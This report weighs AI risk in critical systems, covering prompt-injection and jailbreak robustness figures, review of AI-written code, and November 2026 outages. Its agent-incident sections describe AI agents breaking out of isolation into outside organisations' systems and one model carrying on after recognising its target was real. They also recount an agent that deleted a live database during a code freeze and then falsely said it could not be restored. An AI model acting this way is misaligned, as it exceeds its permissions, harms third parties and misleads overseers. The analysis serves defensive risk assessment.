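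Safeguards outside the model account for part of the progress. In May 2026, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, VentureBeat reported. Two months later, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

All these results depend on the attacks testers had at the time, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated. The security company PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its set of attacks on realistic office tasks, succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon, which had one of the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

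A new version of a model can also be less robust than the previous one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI observed weaker resistance to jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) and then adjusted when GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests.

### Why a patch is not enough

An ordinary security flaw is usually in particular lines of code. Databases, for instance, once had a flaw much like prompt injection, in which the database would run a command that a customer typed into a form asking for a name. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the fix works for every possible name.

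Nobody has found an equally dependable separation inside a language model. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that there may never be a complete fix in the model itself, according to Superalign. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. Developers therefore retrain their models to resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company built an automated attacker to find successful injections, then trained its models to resist them. Retraining makes successful attacks rarer, but developers cannot point to a changed line of code and show that it has eliminated a whole class of attack. The same is true of adversarial pictures. A backdoor is even harder to remove, because the developers may not know it exists.

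Engineers can repair the software around a model as they would any other software, and EchoLeak has a number in the public catalogue of software flaws. But blocking one route leaves the model just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions that arrive by another. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a hidden input made Copilot leak a password, and that a similar attack extracted users' private data from the chatbot Grok.

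A more dependable approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses fixed rules about where information may flow, so its protection does not depend on the model's judgement. Such rules can be checked like conventional code, but they may block useful work. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything out after reading a stranger's email cannot reply to it.

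### What this does to a risk estimate

Engineers can use a fair sample of inputs to estimate how often chance errors will cause harm. If a component misreads one sign in 10,000 and a fleet passes a million signs a day, they should expect about 100 misreadings a day. The estimate may be wrong if conditions such as the weather change, but such changes are not aimed at the signs the component reads worst, as an attack can be.

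How often attackers cause errors depends mostly on what they do. Suppose 100 hospitals use an assistant that reads referral letters and resists injection as well as Opus 5 did on Gray Swan's attacks. If nobody attacks one year and someone sends 15 malicious letters to each hospital the next, the expected number of hospitals affected rises from zero to two, even though the assistant and its error rate on ordinary letters haven't changed. The second year could be much worse, because an attacker who finds one letter that works can send it to every hospital with a similar set-up.

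Engineers therefore need two estimates, one for errors that occur by chance and one for errors an attacker could cause. The second requires judgements about who might attack, what they would gain and how often they could try. Accuracy tests provide none of this information. Attack tests help estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed, but only for attacks the testers have thought of.

### Whether attackers would bother

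There are good reasons to think these attacks add little to the risk at present. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down, and a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers can try a stolen password. Both are easier than designing an adversarial sticker or planting documents in training data. AI may make ordinary intrusion easier still, since OpenAI reports that Astra can find previously unknown software flaws. There seems to be no public count of physical attacks on deployed AI, and the sticker results that the National Academies cite come from demonstrations rather than crimes.

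The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit this view, at least for physical attacks. EchoLeak and the leaks from Copilot and Grok exposed data but injured nobody, and a security researcher carried out the Grok attack. These incidents do not show criminals choosing prompt injection over stolen passwords.

Attacking an AI assistant may sometimes be easier than ordinary intrusion. An attacker who uses prompt injection only has to put text where the assistant will read it, without needing a password or breaking into the computer. Grok was still leaking data in August, although its developer had received a warning in June. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke at least one model, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent across models. The contestants could win prizes and faced no punishment, so they probably tried harder than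 most criminals would, but their results suggest that the necessary skill is fairly common.

There may also be few known attacks because attackers have had little to gain. Few organisations yet let agents act without approval, as the survey of UK financial firms found, and an injected instruction does less damage when the model can only draft a reply for a person to read. Vandalism and conventional hacking are probably still the greater concern for self-driving cars. But prompt injection already belongs in the hazard analysis for any assistant that reads messages from strangers and can change records or send data, even if nobody has yet used it to cause physical harm.

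## AI-written code and agents with access to live systems

A critical system can contain an error made by AI even if it runs no AI itself. A water company's pump controller may use only ordinary rules, but if a language model wrote some of them, one may convert gallons to litres wrongly. An AI agent that maintains the system from outside can also introduce errors when it installs updates, changes settings or deletes old files. Hidden instructions from an attacker can cause errors in both the code and the agent's actions, but most of these errors occur without an attacker.

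AI-written code is easier to check than a neural network because people can read it, so the conventional methods of checking software still apply. Whether anyone uses them depends partly on how much code there is to read.

### What the studies of AI-written code measured

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main program. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert, or undo, it. Researchers roughly measure quality by the share of changes that teams merge and the share that they revert.

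*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that wanted to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

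| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues attributed a factor of about 1.5 to AI after comparing each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some decline.

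A count of reverts includes only the defects that somebody notices and chooses to undo. If a change leaves out a check on who may open a patient's record, the program works normally until someone exploits the gap, so the change counts as a success. These measures are therefore most likely to miss security flaws and errors in rarely used functions. The company also sells a customer support platform, where a defect does far less harm than one in a flight control computer.

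The number of faulty changes can also grow while their share stays stable or falls. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 and reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, which means a smaller share of changes was reverted even as the number of reverts grew. In a critical system, the number of defects in service matters more than the share of changes that contain one.

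The largest change was in who reviewed the code. The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 1,000 pull requests before, about 110 had no human review. Over a later period of the same length, there were 3,100 pull requests for every 1,000 before, and about 990 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. AI reviewers examined many of these, but He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers.

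Public software projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that humans typically reviewed AI-assisted changes at a rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review, and that developers who did not own the code got such changes approved faster than core members did.

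*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that teams merged agents' changes faster on average than human ones, but changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' changes may have merged faster because people gave agents narrower tasks. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, after adjusting for their size.

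The evidence on longer-term quality is also mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), an earlier study of open-source projects by He and colleagues, found that the AI coding tool Cursor sped up development at first but made the code more complex over time. They also cite Popescu and colleagues (2026), who found that developers rewrite agents' code more often. But in a controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI* (2026), Borg and colleagues had developers extend code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain.

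Complexity matters most during an emergency, when engineers have to repair code under pressure. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* describes a growing concern that no engineer will fully understand a system when it fails in a new way. The outages of November 2026 do not show how often AI-written code is to blame. Microsoft had not attributed its own outage to such code, and the banks and officials in Stanciuc (2026), *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

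### How an agent's action becomes harmful

An agent that works on a live system can turn an error into a failure within seconds. Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an agent to clear a warning that a server is running out of disk space. Harm could arise as follows:

1. The goal is broad. It specifies the result, no more warning, and leaves the method open. The agent could compress files, delete them or raise the threshold for the warning.
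2. The agent has incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. A folder named "old" holds the only calibration records for the chlorine sensors. The engineers know this, but nothing the agent has read mentions it.
3. The agent has wide permissions. It works through the engineer's own account, which can delete anything on the server.
4. Nobody has to confirm an irreversible step. The model produces a command to delete the folder, the surrounding program runs it at once, and the server keeps no copy.

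The engineer could have prevented the loss at any of these points, for example by naming the files to remove or by giving the agent an account that cannot delete files. A new contractor could make the same mistake, but might ask a colleague what was in the folder and would probably work slowly enough for someone to notice.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people program by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, but the agent deleted the application's live database during the freeze. According to SFist (2025), the agent had clear instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

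The agent then wrongly reported that restoring the database was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", and Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. If he had believed the false report and given up on the data, it could have done more damage than the deletion.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and described a "catastrophic failure of judgment". News reports repeated the word "panicked", but it is poor evidence of the cause. A language model can write a plausible confession as easily as any other text, and this one had just given a false account of the database. A log of the commands and permissions would be much better evidence.

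Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating each customer's development database from the live one. Fortune reports that it also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

The code freeze was a text instruction, which a language model usually but not always follows. Separating the databases removes a permission, so the same delete command issued by the agent during development now destroys test data, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

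### The Amazon disruption

Amazon Web Services rents computing to other organisations. In mid-December 2025, one of its systems was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The Financial Times first reported the interruption, citing people familiar with the matter, and The Standard carries a Reuters summary. Kiro's solution was reportedly to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the system ran. The Financial Times also described a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

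Amazon disputes this and, in its published reply, attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". In a narrower denial quoted by The Decoder, the company said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

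The Decoder also reports that Amazon considers AI's involvement a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But a misconfigured role only makes a deletion possible, and a person or an agent still has to issue the command. Finding out whether AI made that more likely would require comparing how often engineers and agents issue destructive commands when doing similar work under similar permissions. Neither a single interruption nor a general statement that mistakes are no more common with AI provides that comparison.

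As a remedy, Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, the ones customers use. This review could stop a harmful change whether an engineer or an agent makes it.

### Agents that reached outside organisations

In the Replit and Amazon cases, people had given the agents access to the systems they worked in. In 2026, several agents being tested at AI laboratories entered the systems of organisations that had not given them permission.

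The best-known case began with OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July its agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company's investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents break the rules by reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was.

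The agents' goal was to solve a set of security problems, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time to work on it (Fortune, 2026). A goal with a precise desired result can therefore still be too broad if nobody has said when to stop trying.

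OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic identified all three incidents, the earliest from April, the day after the search began. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

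Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. According to Anthropic, the models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. This is an extreme case of incomplete knowledge of the surroundings, because the people in charge had supplied false information. But that does not explain why Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

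The Australian case is closer to ordinary use, because the agent's task did not involve attacking software. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research public medical spending. After the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it some information, the agent gained unauthorised access to the portal. It read public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company's statement that the models "took actions we did not intend".

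Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the discovery from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal. No one noticed.
- By 12 August OpenAI had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day.
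- On 15 September the agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system separate from the one that handles patients' claims. The delay in detecting the intrusion is more troubling, because if the agent had altered the published figures, researchers could have used them for almost three months before Services Australia knew. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems did not detect the intrusion.

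Outsiders discovered other cases. OpenAI reported in August that two external testing partners had found its models acting beyond the limits of their tests. In September, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

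These were all test or research systems, often running with fewer safeguards than products have. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a hospital's or utility's agent would do something similar, but they show that an agent can exceed its permissions without an attacker's help and that the affected organisation may not notice.

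### Whose error it is

When Amazon blames "user error" and the Financial Times reports that an AI tool caused the outage, they may be describing different steps in the same sequence of events. In dependability terms, the role that a person misconfigured was the fault, the command to delete the environment, which the Financial Times attributes to Kiro, was the error, and the interruption was the failure. Both accounts can be true, and courts may divide the legal blame differently from either.

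For prevention, it helps to ask what each answer would lead an organisation to change. If the error belongs to the agent, its developer can retrain it to issue fewer destructive commands. If it belongs to the person who set the permissions, the organisation can narrow them. A rough formula shows how the two compare:

harmful actions per month = N × a × p × c

The expected number of destructive actions a month is N × a × p × c, where N is the number of actions the agent takes in a month, a is the chance that an action would be destructive, p is the chance that the agent's permissions allow it, and c is the chance that no other check stops it. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month and one in 50,000 would delete something important. With full permissions and no other check, it causes two such losses a month on average. Retraining that halves a reduces this to one. If the organisation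 instead limits permissions so that only 5 per cent of the destructive commands can run, and a confirmation step stops nine in ten of those, the rate falls to 0.01 a month, or about one loss in eight years.

The numbers are invented, and the real gain could be smaller. Agents that need permission to delete tend to have tasks that involve deleting, so limits on other agents may remove little of the danger. People who confirm hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them. Whatever the size of the gain, permissions are easier to verify than a model's behavior. An engineer can confirm from an account's settings that it cannot delete the live database, but no inspection of a language model can establish that it will never try to.

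"User error" can still be a poor explanation if the investigation stops at the user. An engineer may safely have wide permissions because she knows which systems matter and will hesitate before deleting one. An agent working through her account has the same permissions without that knowledge. Replit separated the databases for everyone rather than telling Lemkin to be more careful with his, which also protected customers who had never heard of the incident.

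Broad permissions explain much less about the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, because no one had given the agents access to those systems and the controls that should have kept them out failed. Restricting the agents' accounts would not have been enough. The laboratories had to strengthen the isolation around the agents, monitor what they did, and train them to stop when a system denies them access. Medicare's portal also had a flaw that its operators needed to fix, regardless of who found it first.

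An organisation that uses an agent to maintain a critical system can let it read widely, work on a copy, and make only changes that engineers can undo. But some actions on live equipment cannot be undone. If an agent switches off a hospital's electricity, restoring it a minute later does not reverse what happened in that minute. For such actions, the agent can prepare the command, and a person who knows what is connected to the line can decide whether to send it.

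## How these errors raise risk, and what fast adoption adds

An agent that cuts off a hospital's electricity can do serious harm with one command. Most AI errors do much less, so the risk they add depends on how many there are, how many of them somebody catches in time, and what the rest lead to. A simple product combines these quantities:

harm per day = N × e × m × s

N is the number of decisions a component makes in a day, e is the share that are wrong, m is the share of wrong decisions that nobody catches in time, and s is the average harm from an uncaught error. N × e × m is the frequency of uncaught errors and s is their severity, so N × e × m × s is the usual definition of risk, frequency times severity, with the frequency split into three parts.

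Suppose a pharmacy chain uses software to approve a million prescriptions a day, and the software gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a day. If pharmacists catch 90 per cent of these errors, 10 patients a day take home the wrong medicine. If one in 500 of those mistakes causes a serious injury, the chain should expect a serious injury about every 50 days.

Harm can increase even when the model improves. Suppose the supplier halves the error rate, and the chain responds by extending the software to four million prescriptions a day, so the number of errors rises to 200 a day. If the chain hires no more pharmacists, each has four times as many approvals to check, and the share of errors they catch might fall to 80 per cent. Then 40 patients a day would get the wrong medicine instead of 10. A milder version of this effect occurred at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where teams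 reverted a smaller share of changes but more changes in total.

The errors that get through are also unlikely to be typical. A pharmacist will probably notice a dose a hundred times too high, but may miss a normal dose of a drug with a similar name. Engineers should estimate s from the uncaught errors alone, because the average harm of all errors could be much higher or lower.

### What the AI replaces

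To decide whether to use the software, the chain would need to compare its ten uncaught errors a day with the number that got through when staff approved prescriptions. Suppose staff got one prescription in 5,000 wrong, or 200 a day, and their colleagues caught 95 per cent of those mistakes. Ten a day would have got through, the same number as with the software. Although the software makes half as many errors, patients would be no safer, because its errors are harder to catch. If colleagues had caught only 80 per cent, 40 mistakes a day would have got through, and the software would reduce that number by 30.

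Whether AI adds risk depends on what would happen without it. A driverless taxi usually replaces a human driver, so Waymo's crash record means little until somebody compares it with that of human drivers on similar roads. If nobody was watching patients for sepsis at night, even a mediocre alarm could save lives, though the time nurses spend on false alerts counts against it. But where AI would replace conventional software that almost never fails, such as an airliner's flight controls, it could raise the risk greatly even if it outperforms people.

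### One model at many sites

The formula gives an average, and two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use triage software that fails on 0.1 per cent of days. On average, one hospital's software fails each day, whether the failures have separate causes or share one, such as a flaw in a model that all the hospitals use.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
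|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more hospitals fail together | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 1,000 days |
| All 1,000 fail together | Practically never | About once in 1,000 days |

When one hospital's software fails, ambulances can take patients elsewhere. Suppose the region's spare staff and beds can make up for 20 failures at once. The hospitals will practically never need more than that if their failures have separate causes, but a shared cause would leave 980 hospitals without help on the day they fail together. The harm from each failure therefore depends on how many others happen at the same time, so expected harm can't be calculated by multiplying the average number of failures by a fixed severity.

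When several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a failure can also disable a backup that uses the same model as the part it is meant to replace.

Sharing a model can still make sense, because a large supplier can test it more thoroughly than any one hospital could and can repair a flaw everywhere with one update. Suppose the shared model fails on only 0.01 per cent of days. The average across all 1,000 hospitals falls to one failure every ten days, but the hospitals still fail together, about once in 27 years. Sharing is then the better choice unless 1,000 failures on one day do more than ten times as much harm as 1,000 failures on separate days. They probably don't for a billing assistant, but they might for triage.

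Real hospitals would fall somewhere between the two columns, because they treat different patients and set up their software differently. A shared error can also go unnoticed. If a model underestimates the risk for patients on a new drug, it will do so at every hospital that uses it, so doctors who compare their results with those of a neighbouring hospital that uses it will find nothing unusual.

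### Tight coupling and the pace of change

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a problem spreads before anybody can work out what it is.

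A hospital laboratory is loosely coupled to the wards if a doctor reads each result before changing a treatment. The doctor can question a strange result, and if the laboratory's software stops working, staff can telephone. If an AI component reads the result and adjusts a drug pump itself, treatment is faster, but a wrong reading changes the dose at once. AI often tightens coupling in this way because much of its appeal is removing the wait for a person.

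Fast adoption adds risk of its own, partly by shortening tests. Suppose a hospital tests a new component with a defect that appears at random, on average once in 30 days of use. A 90-day test has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the defect, while a one-week test has a 21 per cent chance. After the shorter test, the hospital is much more likely to discover the defect while treating a patient.

New parts may also have to work with old equipment that wasn't designed for them. A database that serves a few dozen clerks may slow down or crash when an agent sends it hundreds of queries a second. A US intelligence official told CBS News that the volume and speed of changes can overwhelm ageing equipment (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

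Organisations that hurry tend to make more changes at once. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something, an organisation that installed them all would have had a 16 per cent chance of at least one breakage in the earlier month and 75 per cent in the later one. Fixes can also conflict with each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 14,000 to nearly 980,000, although most of those pairs affect unrelated products. When something breaks, engineers have to work out which of many recent changes caused it.

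An organisation that adopts AI quickly may also give up the old way of working before it knows how the new one fails. If the pharmacy chain's software stopped, its staff would have to approve four million prescriptions a day by hand. At 200 a day each, that would take 20,000 pharmacists, which is presumably more than the chain still employs. The pharmacists it still has may not have approved a prescription without the software for years.

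### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

A series of US outages in November 2026 made the pace of change a political issue. In the most visible one, on Friday 13 November, radio communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft en route. The outage began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide until 8.15 p.m. According to MeriTalk, operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Travel Noire (2026) reports that some radios and radar feeds kept working and that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

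Officials trace the trouble to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing copper telephone lines with optical fibre. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install a router there on 21 October. When a technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a defect. He had difficulty configuring the router but went ahead, and excessive traffic flowed through a backup copper line. Older network equipment then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

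The parties disagree about why one installation could do so much damage. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says the switch to fibre made worse. Cisco, which made one of the types, blames L3Harris. It argues in an internal analysis that the contractor put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they are better suited to its centre, and then prolonged the instability by being slow to notice it. The Wall Street Journal obtained the analysis, and its report appears in Hindustan Times as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

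Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the other device, says the device worked as configured. HPE's chief executive denies that it was a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change. HPE says it received no request, which fits the Journal's report that the request went to Cisco.

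The network was already running 68 devices of the same model. WPXI (2026) reports that L3Harris has not explained why this one caused so much trouble when the others had not. The defective fibre line may be the reason, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also pointed to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where equipment had been replaced about three weeks earlier.

Everyone giving an account has an interest in how the incident is explained. L3Harris has an FAA contract, under which it billed $950 million in fiscal year 2026, Cisco and HPE sell network equipment, and Duffy is asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. On 2 December, Duffy requested an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of the FAA's oversight of the company. He says L3Harris withheld its logs from the day of the incident, but the company says FAA officials had access to them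 from 14 November.

None of these accounts involves AI. They fit Perrow's description of a complex, tightly coupled system, because a routine job at a remote site destabilised most of the country's control centres and locating the source took hours.

### The Microsoft outage

A day earlier, on 12 November, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online had gone down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, along with services that depend on it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to the service. A fix for those servers had introduced the defect in July.

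The fix involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks could be waiting that a server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested the fix on less powerful machines. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company introduced the fix gradually over several weeks, after which it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

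On 12 November, three ordinary conditions coincided. A routing problem moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, onto the gateways used by Exchange Online. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was out of service. Traffic then rose to its daily North American peak. Microsoft's preliminary account attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report also says the servers could have handled all three conditions if the defect had not been there.

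A safeguard in Microsoft's traffic system then spread the failure. When a server stops responding, the system sends its requests to other servers, which normally keeps users from noticing. But every server had the same defect, and each failure increased the load on the rest. Losing 14 per cent of servers raises the load on the others by about 16 per cent, and losing 80 per cent would raise it to five times the normal level. The defect affected the whole fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive.

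The outage shows how conventional software can fail in many places from a shared cause. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain, they affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services. Some staff turned to paper records, which helped but could not fully replace the software. Hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer.

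Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the service, later said the component had gone through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Each small failure ended in a recovery, which could reassure engineers even though it gave them little evidence of what would happen when all the servers had the same defect and carried a heavy load.

Microsoft says neither a cyberattack nor AI tooling caused the outage, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft introduced the fix slowly, so haste alone doesn't explain the incident. A single test on newer machines under a realistic load might have found the defect, while three more months under the same conditions might have revealed nothing.

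### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions for hours. In a statement carried by The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, the bank blamed a software bug in hardware systems on its own premises. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that an FBI official traced the problem to a software release from earlier that day.

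Customers of other banks noticed the disruption too. A payment from Bank of America to a Chase account depends on both banks' systems, so it could be slow even though Bank of America's own systems were working, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

It is less clear whether the faulty release was a security patch. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked "the banking outages" to botched patches. Chase called the problem an isolated incident caused by a bug. Both could be right, because a patch can contain a bug, but the bank's statement doesn't mention a patch.

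The next day, the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, began to fail intermittently. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems had not come back up as expected after staff patched PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, US agencies had told organisations to repair two critical PHP flaws immediately or take the affected systems offline. CBS News reports that AI helped find the flaws.

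The NSA described a temporary degradation during "scheduled routine maintenance". Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reports that a source familiar with the situation confirmed Clayton's account of PHP, but that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. The link to patching is therefore fairly well established, but AI's role in finding the vulnerability is somewhat less certain.

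Restoring the network was also difficult. Logging in strained it more than anything else, so the agency told staff to arrive at different times. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, that the network seemed to be working again.

If CBS News is right, AI contributed to this outage without making an error. The tools found real flaws that attackers could have used, and the trouble began when people installed the fixes. A risk estimate that counted only the wrong outputs of AI components would miss this effect.

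### Whether AI was behind the outages

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that he believed AI was responsible for the incidents, citing a technology contact he would not name. The contact thought that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. Neither man produced evidence that an AI system had caused any of the incidents.

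A more modest theory is that AI contributed to the outages by increasing the number of patches. Besides Clayton's statement about the NSA, the main evidence is a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes had caused that week's outages. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks, and Stanciuc notes that her outlet had not verified the report. The pressure to patch is well documented. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its staff in repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches", though his company sells protection against attacks.

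Old and complicated infrastructure may instead have failed much as it had before. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, thinks each of the November incidents has its own sensible explanation and that all of them point to "the complexity and fragility" of the systems people rely on. In November 2009, before AI tools were finding software flaws, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and caused hundreds of delays and cancellations. An FAA report found that a system for warning engineers of overloaded routers had failed.

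The two explanations fit different outages. Patching explains the NSA's problem, and old equipment combined with a bad installation explains much of the ground stop. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the company introduced it in July, months before the October rush, and nothing connects the fix to a flaw that AI had found. The Chase outage could fit either explanation, because the bank hasn't said what it was installing.

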